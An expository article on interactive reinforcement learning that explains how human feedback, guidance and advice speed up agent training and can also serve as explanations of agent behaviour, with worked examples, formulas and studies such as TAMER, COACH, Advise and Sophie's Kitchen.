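# Human guidance as both training signal and explanation for reinforcement learning agents

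## The idea that one human signal can both train an agent and explain it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also sends the agent signals while it learns, such as a word, a gesture, or a press of a button marked "wrong". These signals are usually meant to speed up learning, since an agent on its own may need millions of attempts to learn a task.

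Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that an agent could also reuse the instructions that had sped up its learning to describe its own behaviour, so that a person working beside it would know what it was about to do. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, asked more broadly whether explanations in words could help both agents learn and people use them. Earlier work had used language to help agents learn without considering how the same language could help their eventual users. These two purposes usually belong to separate fields. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, assign communication from person to agent to interactive machine learning, and communication from agent to person to explainable AI.

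### Learning by trial and error

A sorting task from *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) can introduce the basic concepts. A teacher puts an object in zone 2, the middle of three zones on a table. A robot has to pick it up and put it in zone 1 if it is plain, or in zone 3 if it has a pattern.

The state describes the situation at a given moment, which here means the positions of the robot's two hands and the object's position, type, colour and size. Each hand has two possible positions, the object has five (three zones and two hands), and there are eight different objects, which makes at most 160 states. In each state the robot chooses among eight actions, since either hand can move left, move right, pick or place. It then receives a numerical reward, which is −0.1 for each step before the end, +1 for placing the object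 correctly and −1 for placing it wrongly. Either placement ends the episode.

The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as π(s, a), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s. A good policy brings a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in the sorting task, sets how much less. The shortest way to finish takes four actions: move a hand over the object, pick it up, carry it and place it. If the final reward replaces the last step's penalty, a correct sort has a return of −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458, and a wrong one has a return of −1.

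The robot does not know these figures in advance, so it estimates them. A value function is such an estimate: Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the robot corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, all values start at zero, and the robot sorts its first object correctly by luck. The value of the final "place" rises to 0.1. The three actions before it each received a reward of −0.1, so their values drop to −0.01. The update carries the final reward back to them only over later successes, one step at a time.

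The robot also has to reach its first success by luck. Eight actions over four steps allow 4,096 sequences, and almost none of them sort the object. The robot therefore has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. One simple way is to take the action with the highest value most of the time and a random one occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too much exploration is inefficient or unsafe, while an agent that only exploits what it already knows can get stuck in poor behaviour. Najar and colleagues point out that a physical robot's random movements can damage the machine or hurt someone nearby.

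### What a teacher adds

A teaching cue is any human signal that is meant for the learner or that the learner can read. This includes signals a teacher gives unintentionally, such as a glance at zone 3.

The literature uses its terms loosely. "Guidance" sometimes covers every kind of help, but in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) it means human input that biases the agent's exploration. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) sort the signals by two criteria. The first is whether the teacher performs the task, which separates demonstration from the other signals. The second is timing, since feedback concerns an action already taken and guidance concerns one still to come.

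| Signal | In the sorting task | What the learner can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The teacher shakes her head after the robot moves | Whether that action was right; a "wrong" still leaves seven others |
| Corrective feedback | "The right hand should have picked it up" | That the action was wrong, and which one was right |
| Guidance | Before the robot moves, the teacher taps its right hand | A shorter list: four actions instead of eight |
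| Instruction | "Pick it up with your right hand" | The one action to take now |
| Demonstration | The teacher moves the robot's hand through the whole job | A sequence of states and actions to imitate |

An instruction is guidance that specifies a single action. Some instructions are unlabelled, meaning the robot recognises a gesture as an instruction but has to learn which action it refers to. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) assumes that demonstrations show the best behaviour by the teacher's own standard and are given independently of anything the agent has tried, whereas a correction always improves on a particular attempt.

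For learning, the important difference between these signals is how much exploration they save the robot. Evaluative feedback does not remove the need to explore, because the robot must still find the right action before anyone can approve it. For explanation, the important difference is what information remains afterwards. A nod shows approval but does not name what was approved. A spoken instruction provides a name, a demonstration provides an example without a name, and a stated reason ("zone 3, because it's striped") provides a concept that may apply to objects the robot has never seen.

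### Why a trained policy is hard to explain

Even the sorting robot's finished value table is hard to interpret. It holds up to 1,280 numbers, eight for each of 160 states. Anyone can print them out, but the rule "plain objects go in zone 1" isn't written anywhere in the table. Each object has separate entries, so a reader would have to compare the rows for red, green and blue objects, notice that colour and size make no difference, and work out the rule from that. In larger problems, engineers replace the table with a neural network, which has no rows to compare.

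*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, describes two ways researchers have responded. Some give the policy a form that people can read, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. Others leave the policy opaque and explain it afterwards.

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, name two difficulties particular to explaining reinforcement learning. The first is that an agent makes decisions in sequence, so an action often makes sense only together with those around it. For example, a robot may move its empty hand to the middle of the table because it is going to pick something up. The second is a lack of labels. An image classifier usually learns from pictures that people have labeled with words such as "bird", but an agent that learns alone has only states, actions and rewards. Its designers may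 have given the individual actions sensible names, but nobody has supplied data that link what the agent observes to what it does in human terms. Das and colleagues argue that the agent's own quantities don't provide such terms, since a chess move is explained by a concept like "capturing a queen" and not by "higher Q-value".

Guidance supplies some of the missing data. Each time the teacher says "pick it up", she pairs a situation with a human expression for what to do in it. This takes no extra effort, because she is already giving the guidance to speed up training.

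The argument is sound but has limits. Teachers do not comment on every state, and they make mistakes. Their labels also describe what they wanted the agent to do, which is not always what it did at the time or does after further training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that guidance which helps early on can become restrictive once improvement means departing from a person's suboptimal actions. After such a departure, the words used to teach the agent may no longer describe its behaviour. Labels can also come from sources other than guidance. One system that Wells and Bednarz review collected them from people who explained their reasons aloud while playing a video game, then used them to generate reasons for a separately trained agent. Unlike those labels, guidance is used to train the agent it describes, so it may have helped cause the agent's behaviour.

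### Three ways in which guidance can serve as explanation

"Guidance explains the agent" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the teacher's signals become the words in which the agent, or a program attached to it, describes behaviour. If the teacher said "to the left" whenever an object belonged on the left, the robot can later announce "to the left" before it carries one there. Fukuchi and colleagues reuse instructions in this way, and Das and colleagues likewise describe an agent's moves in concepts that come from human experts. Such a description can be accurate about what the robot will do without explaining how it reached the decision.

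A claim about origin traces a behaviour to an event in training. For example, a robot puts striped cups in zone 3 because of an instruction in the twelfth episode. The training log alone cannot establish this, because it also contains thousands of other events. The claim needs evidence that the behaviour would have been different without that instruction. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) provide this kind of evidence for a simulated car by replaying its training log with selected events left out. Their explanations take the form "episode 435, straight + throttle, road departure". The events they trace are the car's own mishaps, but the same question applies to human input. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Cupid, a method that estimates which human demonstrations influenced a robot's behaviour.

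The strongest claim is that training can push the agent to compute in human terms, so that people can read its actual workings. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which routes each prediction through concepts that people can interpret (*AnyBottle*, 2026). The original version needed people to annotate the training data with those concepts. *CDE* (2025) lists several systems that apply such concepts to reinforcement learning. A sorting robot built this way would first have to output "patterned: yes" or "patterned: no", and would then choose the zone from that answer. Its owner could change the answer by hand and see whether the object went to the other side.

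But a component in this design can predict a concept correctly and still carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The robot's "patterned" unit might output 0.93 for red striped cups and 0.97 for blue ones, and the rest of the network could use the difference. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn more generally that someone has to check any claim that a model is interpretable by design.

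### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Much confusion about explanations comes from treating three different qualities as one. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the agent's behaviour. Plausibility is how right it sounds to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it helps someone do a task, such as predicting the agent's next move or deciding when to overrule the agent.

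Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust only the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions. These explanations are useful, and plausible when the answer is right, but they all misrepresent how the program reached its answer. Conversely, the printout of 1,280 numbers is perfectly faithful to the sorting robot's policy but almost useless to anyone standing at the table.

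Asking people whether they like an explanation, or measuring how well they work with it, therefore cannot establish whether it is faithful. Other tests are indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because explanations simplify. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose.

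Human guidance makes this problem worse because words from a human teacher tend to sound right to other humans. Suppose every patterned object in the robot's training happened to be red, and the robot learned to sort by colour. It could still use its teacher's vocabulary to announce "patterned, so zone 3" before each move. Users would find this reason convincing and could rely on it until the robot was given a plain red cup, which it would also put in zone 3.

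## Ways in which human guidance speeds up reinforcement learning

An agent turns rewards into value estimates, value estimates into a policy, and the policy into an action. A teacher's signal can influence any of these four, and Najar and Chetouani call the corresponding methods reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing. They also distinguish between methods that use the signal directly in learning and methods that first build a model of the teacher and keep it alongside the agent's own estimates.

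The second distinction, between absorbed and retained guidance, matters more for explanation. Retained guidance is stored separately, so people can still look up what the teacher approved of, whereas absorbed guidance remains only as changes to the agent's learned parameters.

### Adding the signal to the reward

Reward shaping is the most common way of using human feedback, according to Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The agent learns from the sum of two rewards:

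R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Rʰ(s, a)

Here R is the task's own reward and Rʰ is a number representing the teacher's reaction, such as +0.5 for a nod. An ordinary algorithm like Q-learning learns from both. A nod gives the sorting robot something to learn from before it first succeeds by chance. Q-learning also gives credit for the nod to the earlier actions that led to it.

This carrying back causes the main failure. If the teacher nods whenever the robot moves an empty hand over the object, a correct sort now has a return of 0.458 + 0.5 = 0.958. But the robot can also keep moving its hand over the object and away again, receiving 0.4 for each approach and −0.1 for each retreat. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this forever has a return of (0.4 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.63, so the best policy under the new reward is never to sort anything.

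Such loops occur in practice. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and keep collecting the reward. When Griffith and colleagues tried reward shaping in a small version of Pac-Man, the character sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

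F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the sorting task, let Φ be 0.5 whenever a hand is over the object or holding it, and 0 otherwise. Moving the hand over the object gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Moving it away on the next step gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.45. The two rewards cancel, leaving only the penalties for wasted time.

The same cancellation happens on every path. In the discounted sum of bonuses, each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves it. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is the potential of the starting state:

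F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The best achievable value of each action in state s thus drops by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy don't change. The agent still learns faster if Φ is well chosen, because a good move is rewarded immediately. Ng and colleagues also showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. They proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless more is known about the task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee that the best policy is preserved to potentials that change over time in 2012.

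Human teachers rarely give feedback in this form. To do so, the teacher in the example would have to withdraw the right amount of approval every time the hand moved away.

After training, it is hard to see how reward shaping affected the robot's learned values. A value of 0.7 in its table may combine task reward, a nod for this action and discounted nods for later ones, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. A potential function is easier to inspect because the designer can print it. But it doesn't change the final ranking of actions, so it can help explain why the robot learned quickly, but not why a fully trained robot prefers zone 3 to zone 1.

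### Treating feedback as the value of an action

A nod usually means that an action was good, and not that the robot should collect as many nods as possible. Value shaping builds on this reading. Dorigo and Colombetti did so in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero, which reduces the Q-learning update to

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ f − Q(s, a) ]

where f is the feedback. The estimate moves towards what the teacher thought of this action, and future feedback plays no part. With the hand already over the object, the robot compares the teacher's reaction to "pick" with her reaction to "move away". The prospect of another nod for coming back no longer counts.

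The best-known system that learns from a human teacher's feedback is Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It uses the feedback to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the teacher would judge action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Since people react a fraction of a second late, TAMER spreads each signal over the agent's most recent actions. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019) reports that a later version with a deep neural network outplayed the people who had trained it, which is possible because judging a move can be easier than making it.

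TAMER needs no task reward, but it can use one. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining Ĥ with what an agent learns for itself. One of them adds the prediction to the value function:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

The weight β shrinks over time, so the teacher's feedback has the most influence at the start. However, the two terms measure different things. Along the shortest correct path in the sorting task, the true action values rise as the goal gets closer, from 0.458 to 0.62, 0.8 and 1. A teacher who approves of all four actions gives each the same +1. Her feedback ranks the actions within a state but doesn't indicate the distance to the goal, so adding it to Q can distort Q's information about that distance. Knox and Stone concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does".

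For explanation, TAMER has a clear advantage over reward shaping because it keeps Ĥ, its model of the teacher's feedback, separate from the task reward. An engineer can enter any state and see which action the teacher would probably have approved of. If Ĥ is a deep network, the engineer can't see the reason for a prediction, but the prediction is still about the teacher's views alone.

The same choice arises when the guidance consists of written rules. Najar and Chetouani review two older systems that handled it differently. RATLE, from 1996, built if-then rules into the neural network that estimated the value of the agent's actions, and later training could change those rules. Kuhlmann and colleagues in 2004 put their rules in a separate "advice unit", which raised or lowered the value of an action by a constant whenever a rule applied. With the advice unit, one can still list the rules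 that applied to a given decision.

### Feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy

TAMER rests on the assumption that a teacher judges the same action in the same situation the same way throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was actually preprogrammed. In the first two rounds, it either walked straight across the green (bad), took a detour (alright) or took the shortest permitted path (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

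Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical in all three cases, but people rated it by whether it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles the advantage function:

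A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +0.3 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to pick the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.4. The best action's advantage falls to zero as the agent adopts it, which fits the observation that teachers give less feedback over time.

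Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The parameters θ are the numbers that define the policy, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback f moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving more feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

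MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow a ball, then using the ball to lead it to a cylinder and giving one large reward on arrival. COACH keeps a slowly fading record of recent actions, so this reward reinforced the whole approach, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer had composed from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the trial gives little evidence of how well a novice would do.

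TAMER also unlearned behavior it had been taught. In one scenario, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once more for staying, it drove forward. TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower measurement of how good staying was, which pulled its estimate for staying below the one for driving. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

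However, COACH depends on its own assumption about teachers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally under each of three kinds of feedback, including feedback that corresponds to the advantage. The paper also proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

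COACH retains a teacher's feedback only as changes to the policy. Inferring her views from a log of the feedback is risky because, as the dog experiment shows, a "good" may refer to a detour that she would have criticised a few minutes later. To interpret the entry, a reader needs to know how the agent was behaving at that moment, which means saving the policy along with the feedback.

An unrelated algorithm is also called COACH. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it as learning both a policy and a function H(s) that predicts the person's feedback. The prediction sets the size of each change to the policy. A method can therefore change the policy directly and still keep a model of the teacher.

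### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues proposed a method called Advise, which treats "right" and "wrong" as the statements of a fallible witness. Let C be the teacher's reliability, the probability that her label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for a given action in a given state. Then

Pr(a is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

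The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Before any feedback Δ is zero and the probability is 0.5. Each further "right" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C). If the teacher is reliable 90% of the time, that factor is 9, so two net approvals raise the odds to 81 to 1:

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

Two net disapprovals give 0.012. For a teacher who guesses, C is 0.5 and the probability never moves.

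The agent also learns preferences from the task reward. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, combine these with the teacher's feedback by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Suppose that, from experience, the sorting robot gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. The teacher has approved of "right" twice and has never commented on "left".

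| | Robot's own preference | From feedback | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.57 |

The feedback reverses the robot's preference, but less strongly than 0.988 might suggest, because the formula treats each action separately and "left" could also be correct. Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that each state has only one correct action, so approval of one counts against the others. Under that assumption, which the teacher never sees, the same two nods give feedback weights of 0.81 for "right" and 0.01 for "left", and the robot chooses "right" with a probability of 0.98.

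Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured how much more reward an agent gained over 300 games than an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. With constant, perfect feedback in Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.77 and reward shaping 0.54. With labels that were correct only 55% of the time, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as having no teacher, while reward shaping scored −0.47. But in Pac-Man with feedback on half the moves and 80% reliability, Advise scored 0.13, while a method that adds βĤ to the values only when choosing a move scored 0.25.

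Advise needs an estimate of C. An estimate that is too low wastes feedback, while an estimate of 1 makes the agent treat a single mistaken label as conclusive. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 and collected feedback from 26 people on recorded Pac-Man games. Agents that used this feedback averaged 462 points over their first 1,000 games on one board, compared with 444 for agents with a simulated teacher and 426 for agents without any feedback. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, whereas people accepted several strategies. All the agents would eventually have learned both boards, but feedback helped them learn faster.

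A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the method, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. This is true in a sense, but each count has a definite meaning and applies to only one action in one state. Anyone can check the table afterwards and see that the teacher approved of "right" twice for the red striped cup. They can also set C to 0.5, which removes the influence of her feedback, and see whether the robot would choose differently. The result needs careful interpretation, because the robot's own preference of 0.6 comes from experience it gathered while following her advice.

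### Biasing a single choice

The simplest approach leaves rewards, values and policy alone and only influences what the agent does next. If the teacher taps the sorting robot's right hand before each of the four steps, the number of possible sequences falls from 4,096 to 256. For movements that vary continuously, Rosenstein and colleagues in 2004 blended the robot's choice with the teacher's:

a = k aᴱ + (1 − k) aˢ

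Here aᴱ is the action the robot wants to explore, aˢ is the teacher's action and k sets the balance.

Decision biasing limits the damage a bad teacher can do because the robot learns only from the results of following her advice. If she points to the wrong zone, the robot receives −1 and lowers the value of that placement. But she can still keep the robot from the right action while she is present, and her help ends when she leaves. Unless someone logs her signals, the only record of them is the experience they led to.

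Some systems choose between the teacher's model and the agent's own policy instead of blending them. In Knox and Stone's control sharing method, the agent follows the teacher's model with a certain probability and its own policy otherwise. In a 2012 method by Pradyot and colleagues, the agent compares how far each source's top-ranked action is ahead of its second, and follows the source with the larger gap. Control sharing did badly in tests by Griffith and colleagues, scoring −2.87 in Pac-Man when feedback was unreliable. But switching has an advantage for explanation, because the program can record which source each action came from, so a statement like "I did this because of your instructions" can be checked for that decision.

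### Learning to follow advice, then to do without it

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) build training around advice and then remove it. The agent first practises simple tasks while receiving advice such as "go west", and earns rewards for following it. This trains a policy q(a | s, τ, c) that chooses an action from the state s, the task τ and the advice c. Once the agent understands simple advice, it can help teach a second policy to follow more abstract advice. A coach guides the agent with step-by-step directions, and the second policy learns to produce the same actions from a description like "open the blue door".

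In the next phase the coach talks the agent through a new and harder task. The computer stores every state, action and piece of advice. It then trains a final policy π(a | s, τ) to reproduce the actions without the advice, by maximising

E [ log π(a | s, τ) ]

over the stored data. This step is the distillation. The advice c is in the data but not in the formula.

The method saved a good deal of supervision in simulated mazes. Watkins and colleagues counted every piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit of supervision. With the best form of advice, a nearby point to head for, their agents needed an eighth as many units as agents that learned from demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as agents that learned from frequent rewards. These figures include the units used in learning to follow advice, spread over four mazes. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that counting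 all units equally is a strong simplification. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually reached near-perfect success after a million units, while their method levelled off below that. Trials with human coaches showed a similar pattern but had only two or three runs per condition.

Distillation is the clearest case of absorbed guidance. The coach's advice determined nearly every action in the training data, but the final policy doesn't take advice as input and has no part that corresponds to it. Someone who kept the earlier policy q could search for the advice that would have led q to take the same action, and offer it as a description ("I'm heading for the blue door"), even if nothing in the final policy represents a blue door.

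An agent trained with advice may not learn what the words mean. Watkins and colleagues note that advice to open a door tends to come when there is a door in front of the agent. The agent can then learn to open doors whenever it sees one and ignore the advice, so the phrase "open the door" would accompany the behaviour without influencing it.

### Guidance with a stated degree of uncertainty

The methods so far either treat all of the teacher's advice as correct or apply one reliability figure to all of it. But a teacher may be sure about one part of a task and unsure about another. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), Dagenais and David attach a degree of uncertainty to each piece of advice. They test this on a frozen lake, a grid that an agent has to cross without falling into holes. An adviser rates individual squares from −2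 (avoid) to +2 (go there), in lines such as "[1,1], −2".

A program converts each rating of a square into belief that the square is good, disbelief, and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. A rating of +2 with u = 0.5 becomes a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0. The program then merges these values with the agent's starting policy, which gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. The merging rule discards the part on which the two sources contradict each other and rescales the rest. This raises the probability of moving onto the recommended square from 0.25 to 0.4, before a final adjustment makes the probabilities of the four directions add up to 1 again. The probability would rise to only 0.29 at u = 0.8 and to 1 at u = 0.

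Dagenais and David used a lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of them holes. The agent made 10,000 attempts to cross it and got one point each time it reached the goal. One of them acted as the human adviser. They also wrote a program that rated every hole and the goal. The table gives average total points over 30 runs. Without advice, the average was 698.

| Uncertainty u | Person rates 10% of squares | Person rates 5% of squares | Program rates holes and goal |
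|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 | 9,915 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 | 8,949 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 | 5,216 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 | 2,178 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 | 524 |

About seven well-chosen ratings were enough to increase the agent's success more than tenfold. At an uncertainty of u = 0.6 or higher, the differences from the unadvised agent were no longer statistically significant. However, both advisers had full information about the lake, and the researchers set the uncertainty afterwards. The results therefore show how much benefit is lost by discounting good advice, but not whether stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice, which would be the main reason to state it.

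The adviser's file is unusually easy to read, since each line names a place, gives a judgement and can state how uncertain the adviser is. But the program merges the file into the policy only once, before the agent takes its first step, and training then changes the same probabilities over 10,000 attempts. The file therefore accurately records what the adviser thought at the outset, but doesn't show which advice still affects the trained agent.

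## How people teach robots, and what the robot has to show them

The methods in the previous section each give a teacher's signals a fixed meaning. Reward shaping treats a nod as a reward to collect, and Advise treats it as evidence that the last action was right. People don't necessarily use the signals in these ways, and how they teach depends on what they can see of the robot's progress. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game.

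### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1. Sophie used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75.

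Participants could only use the mouse to send Sophie rewards between −1 and 1, which the instructions described as feedback. They could not give orders. They could click on an object to indicate that a message was about it. The algorithm ignored this and treated every message as an ordinary reward, but the researchers got an idea of what people meant from the log. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

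Many participants used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had done nothing with these objects that deserved praise, so such a reward could only be a suggestion to use them.

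Q-learning misreads these suggestions. Suppose all values are zero, Sophie puts down the spoon, and the player rewards the empty bowl with +1, meaning "take this next". The update credits the action Sophie has just taken:

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The message would also mislead anyone who later used the log to explain Sophie's behaviour, because it looks like approval of putting down the spoon.

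Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most already did so in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. With reward shaping, too much praise can create loops like the sorting robot's.

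Later experiments tested a remedy for each. The first was a separate way to send encouragement. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper *Teachable Robots*, this evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards. The second was an "undo" response, in which Sophie reacted to a clearly negative reward by reversing its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. In an online experiment with 97 people, this reduced the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4 and the number of actions before the first success from 209 to 165. Total actions fell from 256 to 224, but that difference was not statistically significant. Undoing a mistake improves Sophie's exploration and also shows the teacher that the criticism had an effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

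### A separate channel for guidance

People were already trying to guide Sophie, so Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, changed the game to let them. Before Sophie acted, a player could now draw its attention to an object, and Sophie would choose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise, it chose an action using its learned values. Rewards worked as before.

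The comparison involved 28 players without specialist training. The table gives the averages for each group.

| | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Time spent in useful states | 60% | 72% |

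Guidance more than halved the number of actions by narrowing Sophie's exploration, as the tap on the hand narrowed the sorting robot's in the earlier example. Players who gave guidance kept Sophie in "useful" states, those on a reasonably direct route to a finished cake, for more of the time.

The extra channel also makes the teacher's messages easier to interpret afterwards. When feedback and guidance share one channel, a reward for the bowl could be a judgement on what Sophie has done or a suggestion for what to do next. With two channels, a log can record that the teacher pointed to the bowl while Sophie was facing the shelf.

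### Gaze as a display of uncertainty

Teachers should ideally give guidance when the learner doesn't know what to do, but they cannot see the learner's value estimates. In the original game, they could not even see whether Sophie had registered which object they had clicked on. Many participants tried object-specific rewards at first, noticed that these had no special effect and used them less. Teachers may therefore stop giving a signal if the learner doesn't visibly respond to it, even when that signal would be useful for explanation.

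In another version of the game, Sophie looked at objects before acting. The program found all the actions whose values were within a small margin of the best one, and Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each. If one action was clearly best, Sophie looked at one object and acted. If four were about equally good, it could look around for four seconds, which showed the player which actions it was considering and gave the player time to help.

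Players used this information. Without the gaze, 85% of their guidance came when Sophie had three or fewer roughly equal options, and 36% when it had three or more. With the gaze, the figures were 79% and 48%. (Each pair adds up to more than 100% because the categories overlap at three.) In MacQuarrie's summary, participants gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was more certain.

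The idea that explanation can speed up learning as well as result from it is based on this. Suppose Sophie looks at the spoon and then at the tray because it has no preference between them. The player sees the hesitation and points to the spoon. Sophie uses the spoon, gets closer to a finished cake and gradually learns a higher value for that action. The next time, it looks only at the spoon, so the player can help with something else.

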